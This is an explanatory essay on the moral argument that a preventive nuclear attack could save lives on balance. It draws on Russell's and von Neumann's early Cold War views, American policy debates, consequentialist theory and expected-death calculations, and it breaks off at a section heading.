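# Whether a preventive nuclear attack can be justified by the lives it would save

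## Preventive attack, first strikes and consequentialism

A preventive nuclear attack is one that a state makes to forestall a threat that may arise later, when no enemy attack is imminent. No state has ever made one, but in the early atomic age the idea of attacking the Soviet Union had serious advocates, including the mathematician John von Neumann and, in a conditional form, the philosopher Bertrand Russell. If a war is coming anyway and will be far worse in ten years than it would be today, attacking now might kill fewer people than waiting. According to the lives-saved argument, the attack is right because it would lead to fewer deaths in total.

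Judging that argument takes some vocabulary from nuclear strategy, a little history and a little moral philosophy.

### Preventive and pre-emptive attack

Politicians often use "preventive" and "pre-emptive" interchangeably. A state makes a pre-emptive attack because it believes an enemy attack is imminent. RAND's *Striking First* (2006), a study for the United States Air Force, distinguishes a state that pre-empts, which wants to strike first rather than second, from one that attacks preventively, which wants to fight sooner rather than later.

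The usual example of pre-emption is the Six-Day War of 1967. Israel, believing that its neighbours were about to attack together, destroyed the Egyptian air force in a surprise raid and then attacked Syria. Historians disagree about whether Egypt would have attacked, but the war counts as pre-emptive because Israel believed it would. RAND calls it arguably the only unambiguous pre-emptive war of the past century.

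The usual example of prevention is Israel's 1981 bombing of Osirak, a nuclear reactor in Iraq. Iraq had no atomic bomb at the time, and Israel acted on what Iraq might do with one later. Scott Silverstone, who teaches international relations at the US Military Academy, describes preventive war as "simply about fear of the future" in the Carnegie Council's *The Enduring False Promise of Preventive War, with Scott A. Silverstone* (2019).

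Real cases blur the line between pre-emptive and preventive attack. The Iraqi threat in 1981 was distant, but Israel's chance to remove it was closing, so the decision had some of the urgency of pre-emption. As of 2004, the Pentagon's dictionary reserved "preemptive attack" for cases of "incontrovertible evidence that an enemy attack is imminent". It described preventive war as war begun in the belief that conflict is inevitable, though not imminent, and that delay would be riskier. RAND finds the demand for certainty too strict for pre-emption, and adds that leaders may want a preventive attack even when they think a later enemy attack is not certain but too likely to accept. This matters for the moral argument because the number of lives an attack would save depends on whether the war it prevents was certain or only possible.

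In *Preventive Intervention After 9/11*, the philosopher Steven Lee doubts that the timing of a threat matters morally in itself, and suggests that imminence stands in for something else. He borrows the lawyer Yoram Dinstein's idea that a state may strike first once its enemy has embarked on a course that leads to an attack and that the enemy can no longer plausibly reverse. Such an enemy has already acted, whereas the target of a preventive attack may only have grown stronger.

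### First strikes, second strikes and deterrence

A first strike is an opening nuclear attack meant to destroy the enemy's ability to strike back. It can be preventive or pre-emptive, depending on what the attacker believes about the enemy's plans.

A state has second-strike capability if it can retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing a first strike. This depends on how many weapons would survive, so a small force hidden in submarines may serve better than a large one parked on a few airfields. Second-strike capability is the usual foundation of deterrence, which prevents an attack by threatening retaliation whose harm would outweigh anything the attacker could gain. Lee points out that deterrence also requires a state to expect that others will leave it alone if it holds back. If it expects an attack whatever it does, the threat of retaliation gives it much less reason for restraint.

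Strategists also distinguish attacks on an enemy's weapons ("counterforce") from attacks on its cities ("countervalue"). Cities are large and cannot move, so a state that wants only to retaliate can threaten them with a few surviving bombs. An attacker that hopes to escape retaliation has the much harder task of finding and destroying nearly every enemy weapon. The American strategists Bernard Brodie and William Borden already disagreed about targets in 1946. Brodie saw the atomic bomb mainly as a weapon against cities, while Borden argued that an attacker should strike the enemy's nuclear forces first because it could easily turn to the cities afterwards.

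In the late 1950s, the economist Thomas Schelling argued that weapons that can only hurt the enemy's population are safer for both sides to own than weapons that can destroy other weapons. Weapons that can destroy other weapons give an advantage to whoever strikes first, so both sides have a reason to hurry. Weapons that can only hurt the population create no such pressure because they cannot disarm anyone. The conclusion is uncomfortable because concern for sparing civilians would suggest the opposite ranking.

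An attack on weapons aims at what would kill people later, but it differs less from an attack on cities than it might seem, because bases often lie near towns and fallout drifts. When the lives-saved argument was most popular, the Soviet Union had few or no bombs to hit, so an attack would have had to target the laboratories, industry and government that could produce them, many of which were in cities.

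### From Hiroshima to secure retaliation

How much an attacker had to fear in return changed quickly between 1945 and the 1960s.

| Date | Event | What a nuclear attacker could expect in return |
|---|---|---|
| August 1945 | The United States drops atomic bombs on Hiroshima and Nagasaki | No nuclear reply |
| 1945–1949 | American nuclear monopoly | A Soviet reply with conventional forces, mainly in Europe |
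| August 1949 | The Soviet Union tests its first atomic bomb | At first, a handful of bombs and poor means of delivering them to America |
| 1952–1955 | Both countries test hydrogen bombs, the United States in 1952 and the Soviet Union in stages from 1953 | Far greater destruction from each bomb that survived |
| 1960s | Both countries deploy long-range missiles in protected silos and on submarines | Retaliation that no first strike could reliably prevent |

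The change was less clear-cut than the dates suggest. The United States kept a large lead in nuclear weapons well after 1949, but in the early 1950s its own planners worried that a surprise attack could catch their bombers on a few crowded airfields. A National Security Council paper of October 1953 foresaw a time when both sides would have so many weapons that neither would want to start a general war. In 1955 a scientific panel told President Eisenhower that by the mid-1960s neither side would be able to win one. The panel expected that period to be dangerous and recommended ways to delay it.

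Anyone considering an attack on the Soviet Union therefore faced a less destructive war in the late 1940s than they would at any later time. The lives-saved argument is strongest in that situation, which also explains much of the argument's appeal to people who were not concerned with the number of lives saved.

### Better now than later

The political scientist Jack Levy, in *Preventive War*, defines preventive war as a state's use of force to forestall an adverse shift in the balance of military power. A state that expects to become weaker relative to a rising rival fears that the rival will demand more, that its own bargaining position will deteriorate, and that any later war will come on worse terms. It may therefore conclude that it had better fight while it still has the advantage, reasoning that Levy calls "better now than later". The shift in power matters more than the particular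 quarrel between the two states.

Levy's *Declining Power and the Preventive Motivation for War* (1987), which first set out his account, ties the strength of the motive to how fast a state expects to decline, how far behind it expects to end up, how likely it thinks a future war is, and how it rates its chances of victory. The later paper adds several conditions. The motive is stronger if the shift looks permanent, and stronger still if the rival is about to cross a threshold that suddenly changes the military balance. Levy's clearest example is getting nuclear weapons. The motive is weaker if the declining state has other ways to protect itself, such as allies or its own arms build-up, or if the rival could rebuild what it lost within a few years.

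Most of this fits the American position before 1949 fairly well. The United States had an unprecedented kind of advantage that it could see was temporary, and many Americans took Soviet hostility for granted. A state is more tempted to use an advantage that will soon expire than a lasting one, because with a lasting advantage it can always put off the decision.

But the temptation does not settle whether to attack, even in terms of power. Levy notes that the United States did not use force to stop either the Soviet Union or China from getting the bomb. He knows of no war in history for which the preventive motive was sufficient by itself. Bismarck compared preventive war to suicide for fear of death. The forecasts behind the motive can also be badly wrong. German leaders accepted war in 1914 partly because they thought Russia would soon be too strong to defeat, but RAND observes that they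 overestimated how fast the Russian economy was growing.

People tend to take bigger risks when they think they are facing losses, and Levy suggests that this may make a preventive gamble more attractive to leaders of declining states than it should be. But leaders also have a reason to hold back, because they face the political consequences of starting a war at once, while the consequences of delay usually fall on a successor. It is hard to say which tendency is generally stronger, and Levy does not claim to know.

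### Counting consequences

"Better now than later" is a claim about the attacking state's interests. Making it a moral argument requires a theory on which good results can make an act right. Consequentialism is the family of such theories, and two of them are relevant here.

According to act consequentialism, an act is right if no available alternative has better expected consequences, counting the consequences for everyone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentialism* explains that in the classic version, a benefit to one person matters just as much as a similar benefit to any other, and the agent's own society has no special standing. A government considering war would therefore have to give the enemy's deaths the same weight as its own.

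According to rule consequentialism, an act is right if it conforms to the rules whose general acceptance would have the best consequences. Whether an act is right therefore depends on what would happen if people in general accepted a rule permitting acts of that kind, rather than on what that one act would do.

The word "expected" has a technical meaning in both. An act's expected value is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by that outcome's probability. If the measure is deaths, an act with a one in ten chance of killing a hundred people, and otherwise no effect, has ten expected deaths. The evidence has to support the probabilities; the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule Consequentialism* (2003) rules out "whatever crazy estimates" a person might hold.

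The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Act and Rule Utilitarianism* compares rule consequentialism to a stop sign, at which a driver must stop even if the road is clear, and act consequentialism to a yield sign, which leaves the driver to judge. Suppose a driver reaches a stop sign late at night, sees nothing coming, and would save ten seconds by rolling through. Suppose also, with invented numbers, that she puts the chance of killing somebody at one in a billion, and that the victim would lose forty years of life, or about 1.26 billion seconds. The expected loss is then about 1.26 seconds, which is less than the ten she would save, so an act consequentialist who accepts her estimate has no reason to object.

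Now suppose that she is tired and has misjudged the junction, and that the real chance is one in a million. The expected loss is then about twenty-one minutes, far more than the ten seconds she saves. Only one small probability in the reasoning has changed, and she had no good way to check it while driving. Rule consequentialists defend the stop sign on the grounds that drivers often misjudge such things, so a rule that delays everyone by ten seconds has better results overall than letting drivers guess.

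Act consequentialists mostly accept this kind of point. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, they almost never recommend calculating the consequences before every decision. People lack information and make mistakes, especially when biased or hurried, and a society in which everyone broke promises or used violence whenever the consequences seemed to favour it might lose the trust it depends on. But act consequentialists still hold that an act that really would have the best consequences is right, whatever method people should use to find it. Their disagreement with rule consequentialists is therefore narrower in practice than it sounds, but it returns when someone claims to have found an exceptional case, and a preventive nuclear attack would be an extremely exceptional one.

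### What the question is

There are three questions one might ask about such an attack, and they have different answers.

Under modern international law, a state may use force in self-defence or with the authorisation of the United Nations Security Council. On the traditional standard, as RAND sets it out, striking first counts as self-defence only if the enemy's attack is imminent, so a preventive attack almost by definition does not qualify. This is a serious objection, and a consequentialist should care about it because breaking the law has effects of its own. But whether an act is legal does not settle whether it is right.

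Whether a preventive attack would serve the attacker is a separate question from whether it would be moral, and the answers can differ sharply. Levy's account helps with the first question. Imagine an attack that kills twenty million people in the target country and spares the attacker a later war in which five million of its own citizens, and few others, would have died. The attack might look prudent in terms of national survival, but it is indefensible on the lives-saved argument because fifteen million more people die. The count must also include people in countries that took no part, who might die from fallout or from nuclear winter, the cooling and crop failure that smoke from burning cities could cause worldwide.

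Would a nuclear attack made when no enemy attack is imminent be morally right if it led to fewer deaths in total than waiting? Nobody could know beforehand that it would lead to fewer deaths, so how good would the evidence have to be before anyone was entitled to act on it?

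## The argument that a smaller war now is better than a larger war later

Hardly anyone in the 1940s set out the lives-saved argument step by step. It appears in magazine articles, private letters, answers to questions after talks, and remarks that others remembered. Those who made it usually had other reasons for wanting the Soviet government gone. Bertrand Russell left far more evidence of his views than anyone else, and philosophers still disagree about what he was recommending.

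### Russell's ultimatum

Russell was an unlikely person to propose a war. He generally opposed war, including the First World War, and supported the war against Hitler as a rare exception. Blitz, in *Did Russell Advocate Preventive Atomic War Against the USSR?*, calls this outlook "non-absolute pacifism". By 1945 Russell thought that only a world government with the most modern weapons could end war for good, and he saw the Soviet Union as the main obstacle to creating one.

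Russell also saw that the American advantage would be short. In November 1945 he told the House of Lords that the Soviet Union would probably have an atomic bomb within a few years. Lackey (1984) notes in *Russell's contribution to the study of nuclear weapons policy* that General Leslie Groves, who had run the American bomb project, had predicted that the Soviets would not have one before 1965, if ever.

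Russell set out his plan in *Cavalcade*, a popular British magazine, on 20 October 1945. He wanted a democratic confederation of nations that could force others to join. It might go to war with a state that refused to join and would not listen to persuasion, provided that it could win without exhausting itself and that the war's purpose was to make later wars less likely. If the Soviet Union still refused after time to think it over, those conditions would hold, and "a casus belli would not be difficult to find". (A casus belli is an event that a state treats as grounds for war.)

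In the same article, his first statement of the plan, Russell admitted that it was utopian, since the United States would have to give up some of its sovereignty too. Failing that, he suggested, America could keep its monopoly of the bomb and protect any country that allied with it and agreed not to build bombs of its own. He thought this much milder alternative to war would probably keep the peace. Perkins (1994), in *Bertrand Russell and Preventive War*, points out that it anticipated NATO by four years.

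Seven weeks before the article appeared, Russell had written a much bleaker letter to a friend, Gamel Brenan. He told her that the only thing that could save the world was for America to make war on Russia within two years and establish a world empire by means of the bomb. He added that he would "not dream of advocating" it. Blitz reads the letter as an expression of gloom rather than a policy, which seems fair, but it shows that Russell had considered an attack with no ultimatum and thought it would work.

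In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, under which an international authority would control atomic energy and America would give up its bombs. The Soviet Union refused, and Russell's ultimatum now had a definite demand. He told the Royal Empire Society in December 1947 that a strong enough alliance could offer Russia membership on the alliance's terms and threaten war if Russia declined. He was inclined to think Russia would give in.

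The magazine *New Commonwealth* published a similar speech by Russell in January 1948. He said that if the rest of the world were ready to go to war over international control of atomic energy, it was "highly probable" that the Soviet government would give way. If it refused and the West acted quickly, while the Soviet Union still had no bomb, "the war might be so short as not to involve utter ruin". That possibility is the core of the argument for a smaller war now, but Russell offered it as a consolation in case the threat of war failed.

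He was less hopeful in private. Nine days before the Royal Empire Society speech, he wrote to Albert Einstein that the only hope of peace, a slender one, lay in frightening Russia.

### 1948

Communists seized power in Czechoslovakia in February 1948, and that spring the Soviet Union began to interfere with traffic into Berlin. Russell sounded less confident in public. When he repeated the ultimatum in *The New Leader* in March, he did not say whether he thought the Soviet government would comply.

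In April he published an article in *Horizon* that ranked the ways the conflict might end. The best was an agreement to divide the world into two zones and leave each other alone, which he thought unlikely. Next came an early war that America won, then a Russian victory, and worst of all a war that ended in a draw, after which each side would prepare for the next. He expected a war but did not call for anyone to start one, and he recommended building up Western Europe to deter Russia from doing so.

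Russell's harshest writing on the subject was a letter in May to Walter Marseille, a psychiatrist in Berkeley. He thought a war would leave Western Europe "lost to civilization for centuries" but would be worth it anyway. "Communism must be wiped out, and world government must be established," he wrote. He still favoured an ultimatum, but now wrote, "I do not think the Russians will yield without war." He hoped he was wrong, and said it would be an "immeasurable boon" if waiting would let the West hold its lines in Germany and Italy.

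The Marseille letter is poor evidence for the lives-saved argument because Russell was not counting lives in it. The war he described would not be small, since it would ruin Western Europe for centuries, but he thought it justified because it would end Communism and start world government. He had already said in *Cavalcade* that he would rather have an atomic war than see a government as evil as the Nazis' rule the world. Russell seems to have also believed that an early war would kill fewer people than a late one, but that is a separate argument.

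They came together in November 1948, when Russell spoke at Westminster School in London. Somebody asked what chance Britain would have of surviving another war. According to the printed report of the discussion, he saw three alternatives "if the present aggressive Russian policy was persisted in":

- war before Russia had atomic bombs, which the West would win fairly quickly;
- war after Russia had them, which the West would also win, but only after "frightful carnage, destruction and suffering";
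- submission to Soviet rule.

He dismissed submission as unthinkable, and between the two wars "the choice to him, at least, seemed clear".

Newspapers quickly reported this as a call for war. *The Observer* ran the headline "Fight Before Russia Finds Atom Bomb". Russell denied having urged immediate war, and several details support him. He was answering a question about Britain's chances if war came. Earlier in the talk he had recommended strengthening the Western alliance so that the Russians would see they could not win. Blitz treats this as a fourth alternative. Russell's answer gave only three because he was assuming there that Soviet policy would stay the same, and he thought that assumption important enough to have it italicized when the talk was printed.

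Nigel Lawson, later Britain's chancellor of the exchequer, was a pupil in the audience. Decades afterwards, in a letter to *The Economist*, he recalled Russell arguing that war between the superpowers was inevitable and that only an American nuclear attack before the Soviet Union had the bomb could prevent a far worse one. Nicholas Griffin, who edited Russell's letters, replied that Lawson had forgotten the condition Russell had attached. Lawson answered that Russell plainly expected the Soviet Union to persist, so the condition made no difference.

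Lawson has a point, because Russell had written in *Horizon* that he expected a war. A conditional argument is close to an unconditional one when the person making it thinks the condition will almost certainly be met. But memories of a talk heard at school are weak evidence for its exact argument, and Lawson's summary is much tidier than anything in the printed text.

At the same meeting somebody asked Russell how he knew the war would be short. He replied that "some people who knew" had told him. He did not know how few bombs the United States had, which was a closely guarded secret.

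Russell denied for years that he had supported preventive war, then admitted it in a BBC interview in March 1959. When John Freeman asked whether he had advocated a preventive war against Soviet Russia, Russell said, "It's entirely true, and I don't repent of it." He said he had wanted to press Russia to accept the Baruch Plan, with war as a possible last step. He had thought the Russians would probably give way, but "you can't threaten unless you're prepared to have your bluff called". Freeman asked whether he would have faced the consequences and used the bombs if they had not given way. Russell said he would, adding that those bombs were not nearly as bad as modern ones.

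### What Russell was advocating

Lackey calls the *Cavalcade* article "a fairly straightforward call for preventive nuclear war". The article called for an ultimatum first, but the ultimatum demanded that the Soviet Union give up its sovereignty. Lackey thinks that when the demand is so great, a conditional call for war is virtually the same as an unconditional one.

Perkins finds this too coarse. The Soviet Union would have lost the right to arm itself and make war, but it could have kept its socialism and its government, which is very different from losing a nuclear war. He separates three positions that people often confuse: calling for war outright, calling for war unless the Soviet Union accepts international controls and expecting it to accept, and making the same demand but expecting a refusal. In Perkins's view, Russell never called for war outright. In public, from 1945 to 1947,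 he demanded controls under threat of war and expected the Soviet government to agree. The Marseille letter is the only place where he supported an ultimatum that he expected to fail.

Blitz goes further in Russell's defence and denies that he publicly advocated preventive war. Russell proposed a threat, and its purpose was to avoid war. Blitz compares him to a police officer who warns a suspect that he may face the death penalty if he does not confess. The officer wants a confession, and Blitz thinks that only a prosecutor who asks the court for a death sentence is advocating an execution.

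The analogy makes Russell's position look milder than it was. In *Russell and Preventive War*, a reply to Blitz, Perkins objects that on Blitz's wording the Soviet Union would face nothing worse than a threat if it refused. Under Russell's ultimatum, refusal meant actual war, and he said in 1959 that he would have gone through with it. In *Reply to Ray Perkins on Russell's Conditional Threat of War*, Blitz accepts a change in the wording but still thinks the difference between threatening war and waging it matters. A government that has made a threat must decide again before carrying it out, because circumstances may have changed. They had changed by the 1950s, and Russell dropped the policy.

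Perkins has the better reading of the public record. Nearly everything Russell published made war conditional on a Soviet refusal, and he repeatedly said that he would prefer to avoid war. But he told Einstein in November 1947 that he had only a slender hope of frightening Russia into peace, so it is hard to be sure how sincerely he expected compliance that December.

Lackey (1996), in *Reply to Perkins on "Conditional Preventive War"*, argues that Russell's expectations about the chance of war should hardly count in his favour. Lackey imagines a killer who has resolved to murder the next girl he meets in a pink polka-dot dress. The killer is no less wicked if he thinks that such dresses are rare. Lackey adds that a utilitarian should care about the real chance of war, not the chance Russell imagined, and that Russell had very little information about how Stalin would react.

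The polka-dot killer is a poor match for Russell because the killer gains nothing from making his plan conditional, whereas the point of Russell's plan was to get the Soviet Union to meet his demand. Lackey's complaint about information is much harder to answer. Perkins replies that utilitarians judge whether an act is right separately from whether the person who does it deserves blame, and that an honest expectation of compliance bears on blame. That can excuse Russell, but it doesn't make his proposal any safer, because if the American government had adopted it, the number of deaths would have depended on what Stalin actually did.

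### Von Neumann's remark

John von Neumann, a Hungarian-born mathematician and one of the founders of game theory, helped design the atomic bomb and later advised the US Air Force on nuclear missiles. He is often quoted as saying of the Soviet Union, "If you say why not bomb them tomorrow, I say why not today?" He reportedly added that if someone proposed today at 5 o'clock, he would ask why not 1 o'clock.

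The earliest known source for von Neumann's remark is Clay Blair's obituary of him, *Passing of a Great Mind*, published in *Life* on 25 February 1957. It says that von Neumann was making the remark in 1950, but not where or to whom. Later writers mostly copied it from each other. Blitz takes it from William Poundstone's book *Prisoner's Dilemma*, which relies on a biography by Steve Heims, which cites Blair. The number of books that print the remark therefore adds nothing to the evidence for it. A short review of Poundstone's book in *American Heritage*, also titled *Prisoner's Dilemma*, says that *Life* quoted von Neumann in 1950, which would make the evidence look much better than it is. *Scientific American* is more careful and says that he "reportedly" said it.

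One magazine article, published after von Neumann had died and could not correct it, is weak evidence for an exact quotation. Blair had clearly spoken to people who knew him well, including his wife, so the remark may well be genuine. But it sounds like something said at a party and improved in retelling. Blair also quotes von Neumann as saying that war with the Russians was "not a question of whether but when", and as saying almost the same about starting calculations for the hydrogen bomb, so the phrasing could be a habit of either man.

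According to Blair, von Neumann made the remark because he wanted the United States to build more powerful atomic weapons and use them before the Soviet Union had any. He believed that the world had become too small for nations to run their affairs independently, so world government was inevitable, but that it could not come while Soviet Communism controlled half the globe. Like Russell, he hoped that war would lead to a single authority over the whole world, but unlike Russell, he offered the Soviet government no way to avoid the attack. Blitz makes the same comparison, noting that von Neumann's sentence begins with "if" but sets no condition the Soviet Union could meet.

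Blair describes a policy of attacking before the Soviet Union had the bomb, but the von Neumann remark he quotes dates from 1950, the year after the first Soviet test. People who quote the remark rarely mention this problem. If von Neumann was still asking "why not today?" in 1950, he was proposing to attack an enemy that already had nuclear weapons. He must have thought that a few Soviet bombs were an acceptable risk compared with the many that would come later. Blair gives no figures for either risk, and no estimate by von Neumann of the deaths on either side.

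Some lists of supporters also include the physicist Leo Szilard, but the evidence is weak. In 1944 he wrote that the great powers would have to control deposits of bomb material, by force if necessary, which is very different from proposing an atomic attack on the Soviet Union.

### The argument in Washington

American officials discussed preventive war too, though many avoided the phrase. Gentile, a military historian, writes that the idea was widespread among planners after 1945, but that leaders were often cryptic about it because striking first went against a powerful American ideal. Perkins cites the secret war plans Broiler and Trojan, which featured surprise nuclear attacks, as proof that the Pentagon supported preventive war between 1946 and 1950. The plans alone do not prove this, because armed forces prepare for many wars that they do not recommend starting.

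The clearest official statement against this argument is in NSC-68, the secret review of American strategy that Paul Nitze and his colleagues wrote in April 1950, when some Americans wanted to go to war with the Soviet Union in the near future. NSC-68 argued that an atomic attack alone would not make the Soviet government surrender, and that Soviet armies could still overrun most of Europe and Asia. It also argued that many people would doubt that the war was just, and that the shock of being responsible for a surprise attack would be "morally corrosive". It warned that a decent international order would be hard to build afterwards, and that a military victory would bring America little closer to winning the contest of ideas.

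Nitze and his colleagues hardly considered Soviet deaths here. They were asking what the attack would do to the United States and its standing in the world. But their practical objection also affects how many lives the attack would save, because an attack that started a long war across two continents might not save any.

Preventive war became a public subject after the Korean War began in June 1950. In August Francis Matthews, the Secretary of the Navy, said in a speech that Americans should be willing to start a war to compel cooperation for peace. Soon afterwards Major General Orvil Anderson, who ran the Air War College, talked to a newspaper about bombing the Soviet Union's "atomic nests". The administration disowned Matthews's speech, and the Air Force suspended Anderson. Time's *Background For War* replied that Anderson could destroy Soviet bomb factories but could hardly expect to find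 the bombs already made and hidden, probably between ten and sixty of them. It added that the Red Army would meanwhile take Western Europe, which would be worth more to the Russians than every target America could destroy.

President Truman told the country in September 1950 that preventive war was a weapon of dictators. In his memoirs he wrote that he had always opposed even the thought of it, and that war prevents nothing except peace. This does not answer the argument that one war could prevent a larger one. But Truman had publicly opposed preventive war while he could still order an attack, so his position was not just hindsight.

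Dwight Eisenhower took the idea seriously in private. In September 1953 he sent Secretary of State John Foster Dulles a memorandum about the cost of staying permanently ready for nuclear war. If the country had to keep this up indefinitely, he wrote, the cost would drive it either to war or to some form of dictatorship. Americans might then have to ask whether their duty to future generations required them to start the war at the most favorable moment. Eisenhower did not recommend an answer, and he was as worried about American freedom as about the death toll.

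President Eisenhower rejected this argument at a press conference in August 1954. He described preventive war as a quick police action meant to avoid a terrific cataclysm later, which is a fair summary of the lives-saved argument, and said it was now impossible. He said an action that left several cities in ruins and many thousands of people dead was simply war, and he would not listen seriously to anyone who proposed it. When a reporter asked whether he also had moral objections, he said there were all sorts of reasons against the idea, including moral ones, but it was too unthinkable in current conditions to need them. His objection therefore depended on how destructive the attack itself would be, and the Soviet Union by then had far more means of retaliating than in 1945.

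### The argument in five premises

Taken together, these sources contain an argument that none of them states in full. Lackey comes closest when he reconstructs Russell's reasoning in utilitarian terms: if a two-sided nuclear war is likely later, a small one-sided war now is the lesser evil, provided those are the only alternatives. Written out so that each claim can face its own test, the argument has five premises:

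1. If the state waits, war with its adversary will probably come.
2. That later war would kill far more people than an attack now.
3. An attack now would remove the threat, so the later war would not happen.
4. No other option would lead to fewer expected deaths than an attack now.
5. The right act is the one with the fewest expected deaths.

Therefore the state ought to attack now.

The conclusion follows from the premises. Suppose premise 1 means the later war is more likely than not, and premise 2 means it would kill more than twice as many people as the attack. Waiting then has more expected deaths than attacking, because the later war's death toll multiplied by its probability is greater than the attack's death toll. Given premise 3, the deaths from the attack replace those from the later war instead of adding to them. Premise 4 covers the state's other options, so attacking has the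 fewest expected deaths of any option and, given premise 5, is the right act.

The deaths from "an attack now" must include everyone who dies in any war the attack sets off, such as a Soviet invasion of Western Europe, and not only the people the bombs kill. Premise 3 is also hard to satisfy. Destroying the Soviet Union's laboratories would have delayed its bomb, but Russell and von Neumann both wanted a world authority to prevent any other nuclear rival from appearing. Anyone who relies on such an authority to support premise 3 has to explain how a devastated and occupied country, and its horrified neighbours, would come to accept it.

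Premise 4 has to rule out submission as well as peaceful rivalry. Russell called submission unthinkable because of what Soviet rule would be like, with its concentration camps. He never argued that it would kill more people than a war, and in *Horizon* he ranked a Russian victory above a drawn war. If deaths are all that matter, surrendering without a war is better than losing one, and it could be better than winning one. An advocate of attack must either show that Soviet rule would have killed more people than the attack, or admit that something other than deaths matters. The admission would be reasonable, but the advocate would then have to give up premise 5 as it stands.

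Premise 5 is also narrower than act consequentialism, which takes into account suffering, freedom and everything else of value, so an act consequentialist could reject the premise. Others will reject it because they think it is wrong to kill innocent people even to save a larger number.

### What an ultimatum changes

Russell's version of the argument adds the option of an ultimatum, in which the West threatens to attack unless the Soviet government accepts international control. Suppose that an immediate attack would lead to N expected deaths, that the threat has probability q of working, and that nobody dies if it works. If it fails, the West attacks. The ultimatum then has (1 − q) × N expected deaths, which is less than N if there is any chance of acceptance. If q were one in four, for example, the ultimatum would have three quarters as many expected deaths as an immediate attack. Anyone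 who thinks that a threat might work therefore has to reject the version of premise 4 that von Neumann would have needed.

This assumes that the warning would do no harm, but it could do a great deal. The Soviet Union could use the time to scatter the attack's targets, and Lackey suspects that the ultimatum alone might have led the Red Army to invade Western Europe. If the warning raised the death toll of an attack by more than a third, a one in four chance of acceptance would not offset the increase.

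The threat might also harden the Soviet position. The American diplomat George Kennan warned in 1947 that tactless threats could leave the Kremlin unable to yield even when it saw that yielding was sensible, because its prestige would be at stake. Blitz considers Russell's failure to answer Kennan a weakness in his case. Lackey adds that Stalin would have believed the threat only if Truman had committed himself to it publicly and irrevocably, which would have made it very hard for Truman to back down if Stalin refused.

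The philosopher R. M. Hare, whom Blitz discusses, argued that making a threat can have the best consequences even when carrying it out would not. A high enough chance of acceptance might therefore justify an ultimatum even if an attack would kill more people than waiting. But if the Soviet government refused, the West would have to choose between attacking and holding back, and the earlier chance of acceptance would no longer be a reason to attack. The lives-saved argument would then support an attack only if war was still likely, the later war would still be far worse, the attack would still remove the threat and nothing else would do better. By May 1948, when Russell told Marseille that the Russians would not yield without war, he had put the chance of acceptance close to zero, so his ultimatum needed almost the same defence as an attack without one.

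## Calculating expected deaths

The first premise of the lives-saved argument is that the later war will probably come, but the argument does not require this. If the later war would kill far more people than the attack, attacking can have fewer expected deaths than waiting even when the chance of war is small. The minimum chance required depends on how many people the attack would kill and how likely it is to work.

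### The break-even probability

Let N be the number of people the attack would kill, L the number who would die in the later war, and p the probability of that war if the state waits. The expected number of deaths from waiting is pL.

The attack might fail, so let s be the probability that it removes the threat. Suppose for the moment that a failed attack leaves the danger exactly as it was. Attacking kills N people for certain, and with probability 1 − s there are still pL expected deaths to come, which makes N + (1 − s)pL in all. This is less than pL only if spL is greater than N, or in other words if

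p > N/(sL).

The right-hand side is the break-even probability. Suppose, with invented figures, that the attack would kill 10 million people and the later war 100 million. The break-even probability is then 10% if the attack is certain to work, and 20% if it has a 50% chance of working.

Daniel Ellsberg, an analyst at RAND, made a similar comparison in *The Crude Analysis of Strategic Choices*. He drew up a table in which the United States and the Soviet Union each either strikes or waits, and assigned a probability to each side's strike. Each side does better to strike first if the chance of an enemy strike is above a break-even point. Ellsberg considered strikes that might come at any moment, so his table fits pre-emptive attack better than preventive attack, but the arithmetic is much the same.

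Two options with equal expected deaths can differ greatly in the probability and number of deaths. The lawyer Cass Sunstein, quoted in a City Journal review of his book *Worst-Case Scenarios*, says that a 1% chance of 10,000 deaths deserves no less attention than a 50% chance of 200. Both come to 100 expected deaths, so anyone who accepts premise 5, that the right act is the one with the fewest expected deaths, has to agree. But suppose a government attacks because it correctly estimates a 15% chance of a later war. There is an 85% chance that it will have killed ten million people to prevent a war that would not have happened, and it will never find out whether that was the case.

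Stern and Wiener's *Precaution Against Terrorism* (2006) describes this as a trade-off between false negatives and false positives. A policy that makes a state less likely to overlook a real threat generally makes it more likely to go to war over an imaginary one.

### When a failed attack starts the war

A country that has just suffered a nuclear attack and can still fight will probably do so, so assuming that a failed attack changes nothing is generous to the case for attacking.

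Suppose instead that a failed attack brings war at once and kills R people, in addition to the N who died in the attack itself. Attacking now has N + (1 − s)R expected deaths, and it beats waiting only if pL is greater than that. If R is also 100 million, the break-even probabilities rise steeply as the attack becomes less reliable:

| Chance that the attack works | Break-even probability if failure leaves the danger as it was | Break-even probability if failure brings war at once |
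|---|---|---|
| 100% | 10% | 10% |
| 80% | 12.5% | 30% |
| 50% | 20% | 60% |
| 20% | 50% | 90% |

The two columns differ because the earlier calculation assumed that a failed attack leads to war only with probability p, while this one assumes that it always does. When R equals L, the break-even probability is N/L plus the chance that the attack fails. If N is a tenth of L and the attack has an 80% chance of working, the break-even probability of a later war is 30%.

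The American nuclear monopoly mattered so much to the argument because it kept R low. A Soviet invasion of Western Europe might have killed fewer people than a nuclear war between two well-armed states. If R were 30 million, an attack with an even chance of working would reduce expected deaths if the chance of a later war were above 25%, rather than 60%.

### From yearly risk to total risk

Few people have a clear idea of the chance that two countries will go to war eventually. It is a little easier to think about the chance in one year. If that chance is r, and it stays the same, the chance of getting through t years without war is (1 − r) multiplied by itself t times. The probability of war at some point is therefore

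p = 1 − (1 − r)^t.

Yearly risks of 1% and 0.2% would both sound small to most people, but over fifty years they add up to about 39% and 10%, respectively. With the invented figures above, an attack that has an 80% chance of working and leads to war if it fails would cause fewer expected deaths than waiting if the yearly risk is 1%, but far more if it is 0.2%.

The choice of fifty years is arbitrary, and it affects the result. Over a century, the 0.2% yearly risk comes to about 18%. An advocate of attack can make p as high as he likes by looking further ahead, but then s has to be the probability that the attack removes the threat for that whole period. As Levy points out, a rival may rebuild within a few years, which would lower s. Suppose that the yearly risk is 1% and the attack works perfectly, but the enemy recovers after ten years and the risk returns to 1%. The chance of war over fifty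 years falls only from about 39% to about 33%. The attack prevents about 6 million expected deaths but kills 10 million people.

The yearly risk may also change. If two rivals learn to coexist, it falls, and waiting fifty years is less dangerous than the formula implies. If nuclear weapons spread to more countries, the risk may rise.

### Posner's example

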